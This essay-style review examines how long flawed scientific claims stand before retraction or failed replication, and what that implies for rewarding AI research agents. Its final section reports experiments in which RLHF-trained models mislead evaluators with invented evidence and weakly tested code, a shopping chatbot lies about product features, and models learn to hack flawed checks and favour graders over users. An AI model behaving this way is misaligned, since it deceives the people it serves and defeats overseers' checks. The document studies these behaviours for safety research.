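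In September 2021, *Scientific Reports* published a paper claiming that an exploding asteroid had destroyed Tall el-Hammam, an ancient city near the Dead Sea. In 2022, the journal published an article identifying errors in the paper's data analysis, but it did not retract the paper until April 2025, as בליזובסקי (2026) recounts in Hebrew in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*. The paper stood for about three and a half years, including more than two years after the errors were public.

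The order was reversed for a 2019 paper in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. The paper, by Michela Giorcelli of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studied a programme that sent Italian managers to the United States in the 1950s. It concluded that training managers there gave firms longer-lasting productivity gains than only buying American machinery. The journal began investigating in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026), and retracted the paper on December 1, 2026. The paper stood for more than five years before the investigation began and almost two more during it, over 2,500 days in total. That is longer than three quarters of the lags at any publisher in the table, except perhaps PLoS.

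The paper's argument relied on budget cuts having limited the programme to five provinces. *Performing the Social Sciences* (Ansell, 2026) explains that this allowed Giorcelli to treat access to the training as almost random, and so to attribute differences between firms to the training. In *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, Cantoni (2026) checked the secondary literature and the archives that Giorcelli cited. He found a substantially smaller programme with no sign of a geographic limit, and could not locate the records of the participating firms.

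Giorcelli then supplied images of documents from the 1950s. A font specialist hired by the journal concluded that nine of the ten contained text from the digital era, according to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). The editor lost confidence in the findings. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

Despite the long lag, the problem seems to have been a weak check rather than an early one. The archives were already available in 2019, and a reviewer with enough time could have looked for the same records. But reviewers rarely do this, and here it took a specialist in economic history.

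Journals may be slow to act on a concern about a paper for several reasons. iSchools' *Retraction Delay* notes that most journals have no formal system for these decisions, that publishers' software was built for ordinary peer review, and that investigators may need confidential data the original reviewers never saw. Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?* adds that publishers may fear for their reputation and income. Many wait for a university to request the retraction, and university inquiries can take years. Science's *Retractions lag for wave of suspect papers* (2024) reports that journals were still slow to respond years after whistleblowers questioned nearly 300 papers.

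A new report from the US National Academies, *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, recommends time limits on editorial reviews. As 文 describes them, a review of a single paper should usually take no more than 12 weeks and almost never more than six months. Journals should also look for problems themselves, for example by monitoring websites where readers discuss published papers. In the economics case, a six-month limit would have saved a little over a year, but it would not have shortened the longer wait before anyone began an investigation.

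The Academies paused publication of their report, planned for November 19, because some references contained errors, and released a corrected version on November 24. According to the Hebrew account, *Science* found references that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) says the references were to real publications and the errors were mainly in authors' first names. Staff had added references after peer review, and nobody repeated the citation check. According to the statement, a full check found that the errors did not affect the relevance of the references, so the errors are no reason to doubt the recommendations.

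### Recent papers look faster than they are

Any average lag is also too short if it includes recent papers. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers a year that it will eventually retract. It retracts 20 of them after one year, 20 after two, and so on until the last 20 after five years. The true average lag is three years. Someone who looks at the last five years of papers would see this:

| Published | Retracted so far | Average lag of those retracted |
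|---|---|---|
| 5 years ago | 100 | 3.0 years |
| 4 years ago | 80 | 2.5 years |
| 3 years ago | 60 | 2.0 years |
| 2 years ago | 40 | 1.5 years |
| 1 year ago | 20 | 1.0 year |

The journal is retracting papers no faster than before, though it appears to get faster every year. Over all five years, the 300 retracted papers stood for an average of 2.3 years before retraction. The other 200 have not yet been retracted and still look sound. The observation period ends before some of the retractions have happened, a problem called right-censoring. A database of retractions makes this problem harder to correct because it leaves out the papers still awaiting retraction and does not show how many there are.

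*Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013), one of the best-known studies in this field, examined 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The average time from publication to retraction was about 33 months. It was 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become quicker to retract, but the same problem complicates this comparison, because the later papers had had at most about ten years to be retracted, as Steen and colleagues acknowledge. Retraction also took longer for fraud than for honest error, which makes sense because authors may report their own mistakes but have a strong incentive to hide fraud.

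Papers on COVID-19 had an even shorter average lag. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (Khurana, Uddin and Sharma, 2024) found a mean of 8.0 months for 400 retracted papers, with about 21% retracted within a month. Intense public attention and the types of fault probably both shortened the lag. Thirteen percent of the papers had journal-related problems, such as duplicate publication or the wrong version of a manuscript, which an editor can confirm quickly. Papers with fake or biased peer review were retracted after 15 months on average.

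But these data end in February 2024. A COVID-19 paper published in January 2020 and retracted after 4.3 years, the median at PLoS, would be missing from the sample because its retraction would have come in spring 2024. The eight-month average is therefore evidence that heavy scrutiny can expose some problems quickly, but we can't use it to estimate how many slow cases remain.

### Retracted papers and wrong papers

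A retracted claim is not always wrong, because papers are often retracted for other reasons. *Retractions*, a slide deck by Retraction Watch co-founder Oransky, lists duplication, plagiarism, image manipulation and faked data as common reasons. A plagiarised paper, for example, may copy a correct result. infoDOCKET's *Why retractions data could be a powerful tool for cleaning up science* (2025), citing Retraction Watch, attributes the vast majority of retractions to dishonesty or fraud.

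In Oppenlaender's figures, 39% of the retractions cite problems with results or conclusions, but this is limited evidence that the findings were wrong. The database allows several reasons for each paper, and Hindawi's mass retractions supply roughly 58% of the entries in this category. At the other nine publishers combined, only about 22% of retractions cite such problems, and even there the results may be unreliable without being false.

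This limits what the lags imply for research agents. A large part of the human record comes from people who bought authorship or arranged favourable reviews of their own papers, and an agent has no obvious reason to do either. The faults that agents are most likely to produce are errors in analysis, invented data and results that nobody can reproduce. Oppenlaender doesn't report separate lags for these, so the table doesn't show how long papers with such faults stood before they were retracted.

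Retractions also miss most wrong papers. The ten publishers issued 46,087 retractions and about 42.6 million publications, or roughly one retraction for every 925. Far more findings than that fail to replicate. A publisher's retraction rate also isn't a measure of how many of its papers are wrong. Hindawi's rate is about 80 times Elsevier's, partly because of differences in how hard each publisher looked. The five leading economics journals had only four retractions ever, according to a May 2025 article in *The Economist* cited by Ansell. That low count may reflect a lack of checking as much as reliable work.

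For the same reason, a rise in retractions can be good news. The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates a symptom of a strained system* reports almost 8,000 retractions in the health and life sciences in 2023. Jennifer Byrne, who studies paper mills, thinks the long-term increase is positive because it may reflect a growing commitment to removing faulty work. In the previous section's notation, d may be rising even if the share of bad papers stays the same.

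Some retractions are mistakes. The database contains 98 reinstatements at these publishers, 86 of them at Elsevier. That is few compared with 46,087 retractions, but any scheme that takes back rewards after a retraction would need a way to restore them.

### What authors gain and lose

While a paper stands, its authors receive credit for it, and some forms of credit, such as tenure, are much harder to take back than a citation. The Giorcelli paper was cited hundreds of times. Before it was retracted, Giorcelli received tenure in 2022 and became a full professor in 2026, by which time the journal had begun its investigation. Nothing public shows how much the paper contributed to either decision, and universities consider a researcher's whole body of work.

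The time limit on investigations can also expire before a paper's problems are discovered. The Daily Bruin reports that UCLA has a six-year limit on investigating research misconduct, with exceptions such as when the researcher has cited the questioned work again within that time. At Wiley, where a quarter of retractions took more than 5.3 years, a strict six-year limit would have expired before many of the slower cases were discovered. At PLoS, more than a quarter of retractions would have fallen outside the limit.

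Authors lose some standing after a retraction. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. Citations to the authors' earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but there was no sign of such a difference after honest mistakes.

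A 10% fall in citations matters because it applies to everything the author published before. Someone whose earlier papers attract 200 citations a year would lose about 20 a year, plus the credit for the retracted paper. But by the 0.70 condition from the worked example, if only 5% of collapsed claims led to a retraction, the loss would have to be 14 times the original reward to deter careless work. A 10% fall in citations seems unlikely to be that large a loss.

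Some authors lose much more than the average. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2025) found that authors often stopped publishing after a retraction, especially if they had little experience or the case drew wide attention. Those who continued publishing retained and formed more collaborations than similar authors without a retraction. Junior researchers seem to bear a heavy share of the harm, even though they may have had the least control over the work.

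Some authors accumulate many bad papers before anyone stops them. Of the 148,508 authors in Oppenlaender's data, 10.5% had at least two retractions and about 1% had five or more. Joachim Boldt had 129, spread across three publishers. Some of these clusters of retractions appear because one discovery leads investigators to go back through an author's other work, so a single exposed paper, even one found late, may put the credit for dozens of others at risk.

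Harsher penalties can make errors harder to find. According to 文, Randy Schekman, who chaired the National Academies committee, told *Nature* that authors face a huge psychological barrier to correcting honest mistakes. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* therefore recommends that editors judge whether a paper is reliable separately from any university inquiry into misconduct. A smaller penalty for honest error would reduce k, the loss relative to the reward, but it might also raise d by leading more authors to come forward. The combined effect could go either way, and no one seems to have measured it.

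### Citations after the problem is known

Researchers keep citing retracted work, and Oppenlaender notes that it also turns up in policy documents. The evidence that iSchools describes suggests that slow retraction contributes more to this than authors' failure to check for a notice. An author who cites a discredited paper has no notice to find if the journal hasn't issued one yet, and the author's own manuscript may then spend months in review.

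Researchers who traced citations of retracted papers through Wikipedia's revision history found that the citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. That is longer than the median retraction lag at nine of the ten publishers. If a developer used citation counts to judge later whether a claim had lasted, an agent could keep earning credit for the claim well after a journal had retracted the paper.

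## Findings later contradicted or not replicated

Most findings that later studies contradict or fail to replicate are not retracted, and nobody keeps a full catalogue of them. To count them, researchers have to search for later studies of the same question or repeat the original work.

### Medical claims and later trials

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, examined 49 studies of treatments and preventive measures from 1990 to 2003, each with more than 1,000 citations. He compared each one with other research on the same question that was of comparable size or larger, or better designed. A claim counted as contradicted if the later research found the treatment ineffective. It counted as initially too strong if the later research found at most half the original reduction in risk, or a benefit that was short-lived or limited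 to certain settings.

Of the 45 studies that reported a treatment as effective, later research supported 20, contradicted seven and found that another seven had overstated the effect. The other 11 had no adequate later test. So of the 34 studies that were adequately tested, 14 (41%) were contradicted or had overstated the effect.

Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six non-randomised studies, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be similar in other respects. Without randomisation, the people who take a treatment may already be healthier than those who don't. Among the randomised trials, the smaller ones were more likely to be contradicted or weakened.

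In 1991, the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women, linked hormone therapy after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. In 1998, a randomised trial found no benefit for women who already had heart disease. In 2002, a larger trial of 16,608 women found that the therapy increased the risk. Reviewers in 1991 judged the claim before anyone had run either trial, but they could see that the study was not randomised. A record of how often such claims collapse would have justified giving this one less credit from the start, although six studies are too few to show how much less.

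Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, did a similar analysis of more recent studies with over 2,000 citations. Of the 24 with an adequate later test, 20 held up (83%), and on average the later effects were about as large as the original ones. Researchers had become more likely to register their trial plans in advance, which may have helped. But the two analyses used different criteria for success, and 65 of the 89 recent studies had no adequate later test. The exposure rate can therefore be low even for research that thousands of papers cite.

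Doctors may also adopt a practice long before anyone tests it rigorously. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed articles published in one leading medical journal from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser therapy, which the team called a medical reversal. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and 79 were inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals.

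The 40% is not an estimate of how many medical practices fail, because researchers may prefer to test practices they already doubt and journals may prefer to publish surprising results. A reversal can also be mistaken. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* identified 68 possible reversals in cancer journals between 2009 and 2018. Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, confirmed 20, refuted four and were inconclusive on three. The other 41 had no systematic review.

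### Survival curves

These counts show how many claims collapsed, but not how quickly. A survival curve shows the share of an initial group of claims that have not collapsed by each later date. It can also account for right-censoring, the problem that made recent papers appear to be retracted faster than older ones.

Take the earlier example of a journal that eventually retracts 100 papers from each year's output, 20 at each age from one to five years. An observer has five years of papers, some of them only a year old. To calculate the curve, the observer counts the papers that have been around long enough to reach each age and were still standing just before it. The share of these that survive is then multiplied by the previous point on the curve:

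S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − retracted at age t / still standing just before age t)

| Age (years) | Still standing just before this age | Retracted at this age | Share that survive | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 320 | 80 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 180 | 60 | 67% | 40% |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

After the first year, 400 papers remain, but 80 of them are only a year old, so their second year has not been observed. The observer drops these 80 from the count at that point instead of treating them as permanent survivors. The resulting curve gives the true average lag of 3.0 years, whereas averaging only the retractions seen so far gave 2.3. Most papers in a real published sample would never be retracted, so the curve would level off well above zero.

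Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, used this method on 100 systematic reviews of medical treatments published between 1995 and 2005. A review "died" when new evidence indicated that it needed updating, for example because a main result gained or lost statistical significance, an effect changed in size by at least half, or important new information about harm emerged.

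By the day of publication, 7% of the reviews had such a signal. The figure rose to 15% within one year and 23% within two. The median review stayed current for 5.5 years, and reviews on heart and circulatory disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. Over the whole study, 57% of the reviews received a signal, so about 40% of the signals had appeared within two years of publication. That share would probably be lower with longer follow-up, because more reviews would have gone out of date later.

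When time is counted from the end of the literature search instead of from publication, only 4% of the reviews had a signal within one year and 11% within two. New trials kept appearing while the reviews were being written and edited, so part of their useful life had passed before publication.

A signal for updating could mean that a review's finding had collapsed, but it could also mean that a treatment worked even better than the review had concluded. The reviews combined a median of 13 studies each, so the curve does not show how long a single new finding would last.

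### Replication projects

A replication project repeats published studies with new data. Most projects count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By the usual convention, a result is significant when data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the best-known replication project in 2015. Of the 100 psychology studies it repeated, 36% or 39% replicated, depending on the criterion. Of two smaller projects, one covered laboratory experiments in economics and the other covered social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

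The newest large project is part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. They replicated 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counts once.

| Project | Original papers | Results published | Years between | Replicated |
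|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2008 | 2015 | 7 | 36–39% |
| Economics experiments | 2011–2014 | 2016 | 2–5 | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 2010–2015 | 2018 | 3–8 | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| SCORE | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 8–17 | 49% of papers |

These gaps mostly reflect when somebody organised a replication project, much as the retraction lags at Hindawi reflected when the publisher started looking. By the earlier definition, the original verifier was early, because exposing the claim took new data. But for many psychology experiments, someone could have collected that data within months if a second experiment had been paid for.

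The SCORE team first drew papers at random, but which studies they repeated depended on feasibility and the availability of researchers. Of 1,500 eligible papers, they started work on 198 and finished 164. Studies that are easier to repeat may be more or less reliable than the rest, so the 49% success rate may not apply to all 1,500. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the samples were too small to show a real difference between fields.

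Effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A claim can therefore replicate and still have been much too strong, as some of the medical claims Ioannidis examined were.

### What a failed replication shows

Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 measures of success to their results, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure came from combining the original and replication data, which favours success because the original data already supported the claim. Measures that required the original and replication effects to be about the same size were among the strictest. Anyone using replication to score research has to choose among these measures, and the choice can change whether a claim counts as replicated.

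A replication can also miss a real effect by chance. In SCORE, the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported, but the chance is lower if the true effect is smaller. If the true correlation is only 0.10, a study with 545 observations, the median sample size in the replications, would find a significant result only about 65% of the time. About a third of such replications would fail even though the effect was real and the original paper had only overstated its size.

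Conditions may also have changed since the original study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. If the result differs, nobody can be sure whether the original was wrong or the new study tested something else. A successful replication may also be wrong, because it can repeat a flaw in the original, such as a faulty measure.

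Quick checks don't seem to be a good substitute for replication. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, another SCORE study, also looked at reproducibility, meaning whether repeating the original analysis on the original data gives the same result. Education had the highest estimated replication rate (63%) but the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%). The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that an agent could learn to produce reproducible analyses without producing findings that replicate.

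### Citations and claims that fail

If early credit went mainly to claims that later failed, people and agents would have a direct reason to produce them. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citation counts for 80 papers from the replication projects in psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the replication results were published. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed studies, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

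*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* attracted a lot of attention, some of it based on a misreading. In a 2024 blog post with the same title, Andrew Gelman notes that a press release misreported "153 more citations" as "153 times more". He and Carol Ting also object to calling a paper replicable or nonreplicable based on one study and a significance threshold.

Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and did not find the gap. His first criticism was that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean. The mean was 438 and the variance 504,639, because a few papers attract far more citations than the rest. Ignoring this extra variance can make a chance difference look significant. However, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's main regression used robust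 standard errors, which are meant to allow for it, so this objection alone doesn't overturn their result.

The choice of papers may matter more. The shared data contained 139 entries, and Raff could not work out which 80 the original team had used, even with its help. He used all 139 and modelled citations year by year, with a separate estimate for each field. He found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. In medicine and machine learning, papers that replicated had more citations. The machine learning result came from a separate set of papers, many of which Raff had chosen out of personal interest.

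Other evidence also points to little or no relationship between citations and replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that the gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined 190 replication attempts in psychology, 80 of them successful. Their data favoured no link by about 13 to 1. Papers in journals with higher average citation counts seemed less likely to replicate, but the evidence was weak. In Ioannidis's medical sample, trials that later research contradicted or weakened had about as many citations in their first three years as the others.

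The 2021 result therefore looks fragile, and it is safer to conclude that early citations are weak evidence of whether a claim will last. Even without extra citations, claims that later fail could still create an incentive problem, as in the worked example, if they take less work and receive about the same credit.

The citation penalty for failing to replicate also seems small. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations to 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate. After the failure, the papers averaged about 21 citations a year, 14% fewer than the roughly 24 that a model predicted without it. The decline grew over time, but other events, such as new criticism of the same line of research, may have caused part of it.

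On average, the original papers appeared in 2007 and the failed replications in 2017. If a paper receives 24 citations a year for ten years, fails to replicate, and then receives 14% fewer a year for the next four, it loses about 13 of the 336 citations it would otherwise have had, or 4%. In the notation of the worked example, k would be about 0.04. The careful method would need k above 0.70 even if people caught every collapse.

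Researchers defend some claims for years after they have been contradicted. Tatsioni and colleagues (2007) studied two influential 1993 papers that proposed that vitamin E greatly reduced heart disease. Researchers continued to defend the benefit in print after large randomised trials had contradicted it.

### Incentives, chance and surprising claims

A failure rate of around half could arise even if researchers follow every rule and don't chase striking results, because a significance threshold selects overestimates. Suppose again that a true correlation is 0.10. With 206 observations, the median in SCORE's original studies, a result is significant only if the measured correlation is at least about 0.14. Every significant study in the right direction therefore overstates the effect by more than a third. If only the significant studies are published, readers will see an exaggerated effect.

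*Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared the first reports of links between various factors and 12 diseases with later analyses that pooled many studies. Even among the 256 links that the pooled results confirmed, 59% of the first reports had overstated the effect by more than half.

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) shows that low replication rates can occur without publication bias. For a result with a given level of significance, the chance of replicating depends on how large the true effects in the field tend to be. If researchers stopped hiding their null results, the literature would be more complete, but a barely significant finding would be no more likely to replicate.

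Surprising claims are also less likely to be true in the first place. In a second 2005 paper, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis argued that a finding is less likely to be true when few of the relationships that a field tests are real. If half of the careful lab's hypotheses in Smaldino and McElreath's model were true, instead of one in ten, the share of its positive results that are false would fall from 36% to 6%. A lab that pursues unlikely ideas will therefore see more of its claims fail, however careful it is. That may be acceptable if the few that succeed are valuable enough, and Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the best replication rate for science.

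Expert forecasts can help separate these explanations. Before the earlier projects announced their results, researchers in the field bet on which studies would replicate, and they did well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may have similar doubts but accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. If so, part of the problem is that peer review is a weak verifier, since it accepts claims that experts already doubt. They could not test this explanation because they did not observe the reviewers' reasoning or the rejected papers.

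The median correlation between SCORE's forecasts, human and machine, and the actual outcomes was only 0.23, although the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* describes people's predictions as reasonably accurate. Reviewers who used such forecasts could give doubtful claims less credit at publication, but would still misjudge many individual papers.

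## Experiments that train models on an early judgement

The scientists behind these findings all earned credit in much the same way, so the human record cannot show how they would have worked under a different reward. Researchers can make that comparison with AI models by training copies of one model on different rewards and measuring whether their answers hold up.

### Judges with a few minutes

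*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to persuade people of wrong answers. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every one of a set of prepared tests (34 on average). The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

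For the reading task, the reward came from a program that predicted human judgements. One version was trained on people's judgements of answers to similar questions, and another on judgements from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programming task, the team watched how people check code and found that they write two or three simple tests, so the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests in the set.

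People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each reading-comprehension answer. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
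|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, one error rate reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two answers.

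After training, errors were harder to find, even though the evaluators put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, and incorrect programs were also harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing.

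When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The check in this experiment was weak rather than early, because the passage and all 34 tests already existed when the model answered, and someone with more time could have used them. Wen and colleagues also did not compare different time limits. Their result is good evidence that a model can learn through training to exploit gaps in a check, but it does not show what happens when the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet.

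Later work on automated checks has had mixed results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) placed models in four kinds of flawed training task and found that they often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, reported more difficulty than expected in getting models to cheat. Qwen models learned to exploit the checks very slowly unless the instructions explicitly asked them to look for exploits. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, after training on examples of some exploits, took up others more readily. A model therefore has to find a flaw in the check before it can learn to exploit it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can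 backfire, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### Feedback before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of timing. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction, so an adviser can get a higher rating by making the person too optimistic. These raters misjudge what will happen next, unlike the evaluators in Lang and colleagues' model, who miss part of what has already happened.

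The main experiment took place in a simulated online shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Training went as follows:

1. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who consulted the chatbots of two stores and decided whether to buy anything.
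2. With *immediate feedback*, the simulated customer then chose the store with the better service.
3. With *hindsight feedback*, the simulated customer first received the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement, and only then chose a store.
4. The chatbot learned from 10,000 such comparisons to give the kind of answer that customers preferred.

Liang and colleagues measured real usefulness separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored:

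U = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

If two televisions had 8K resolution, one priced at $1,438 and the other at $1,860, buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the more expensive one would score 0.77.

The team tried two training methods. With PPO, the chatbot keeps writing new answers during training and a learned program scores them. With DPO, it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. These are the results for a small model, Llama-2-7B, with both satisfaction and usefulness on a scale from −1 to 1:

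| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction was close to the top of the scale. Yet the scores imply that at least 71% of them had bought an unsuitable product, since no other outcome scores below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight truthfully answered that none of the televisions had it. Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO lets the model keep searching for answers that score well.

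Hindsight lowered satisfaction in the simulation, but not among real people. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants to shop in ten scenarios, using chatbots built on another small model, Llama-3-8B, and trained with DPO. Each participant rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

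| Measure | Chatbot trained with immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot. For the chatbot trained with immediate feedback, that rating had no detectable relationship with usefulness.

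The training also affected performance on a task unrelated to shopping. Llama-3-8B was trained only on shopping conversations, but its score on a test of spotting invented statements in answers to questions fell from 57% before training to 50% after immediate feedback. After hindsight feedback, it scored 58%. So a model may carry a habit from quickly scored tasks into other work, which would fit Gao and Wolitzky's model. However, the test measures how well Llama-3-8B recognises false statements, not how often it makes them.

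### What simulated hindsight leaves out

In this experiment, hindsight gave evaluators more information without any real wait. The chatbot could see the television's resolution throughout, so an evaluator with the same product list could have caught the false claim immediately. The immediate check was weak because evaluators lacked that list, and showing it to them might have worked as well as showing them the outcome. The experiment is still relevant to early checks, because an evaluator who cannot see the outcome is in much the same position whether it is hidden or hasn't happened yet. But a research agent may not know the outcome either, in which case it cannot lie about it as the chatbot did.

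Simulation is also much easier for a shop than for research. The shop simulator has to determine whether a television has a certain feature, while a simulator for claims about new drugs would have to predict the results of trials. If a simulator could do that reliably, a developer could use it as the first check, and there would be little need for hindsight.

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can still help because it isn't shown the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence its predictions. With PPO, usefulness was 0.12 when the simulator was the chatbot's own small model, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. This is encouraging, but the agent and the simulator could still share errors. If both predicted that results from small samples would last, the simulated outcomes would keep rewarding claims based on small samples.

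A limited period of hindsight can also end too soon. Suppose the evaluator sees N further steps of what happens, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of an outcome by γ, a number below 1. Liang and colleagues' analysis implies that, as a share of the largest possible difference in value between two ways of behaving, the part the evaluator misses is at most:

γ^(N+1)

In a shop, the outcome arrives in a step or two. For research, suppose each step is a month and the weight on outcomes falls by 1% a month (γ = 0.99). A year of hindsight could then miss up to 88% of the difference, and bringing that limit below 10% would take about 19 years. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a short follow-up gives little protection if most collapses come late.

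Judging in hindsight can also miss information that a chatbot left out. In one of the conversations, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The outcome looked fine because the dishwasher had the racks and the customer never learned about the cheaper one. A follow-up that tests only the claims an agent reports would similarly miss failed experiments and contrary results that the agent left out.

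### Models that learn what the grader wants

The chatbots may have picked up habits that scored well, without the reward-seeking described earlier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured reward-seeking in successive versions of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training, by changing what the models believed about the grader.

Simply telling a model what the grader prefers is unreliable, because the model may suspect a test. The team instead trained each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were the other way round. The two styles were equally correct, such as two ways of building a list in Python. If f is one of the styles, the measure is:

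gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the alternative) − (rate of f when these preferences are swapped)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows users has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the training run. It also tended to grow when the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership instead of users. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

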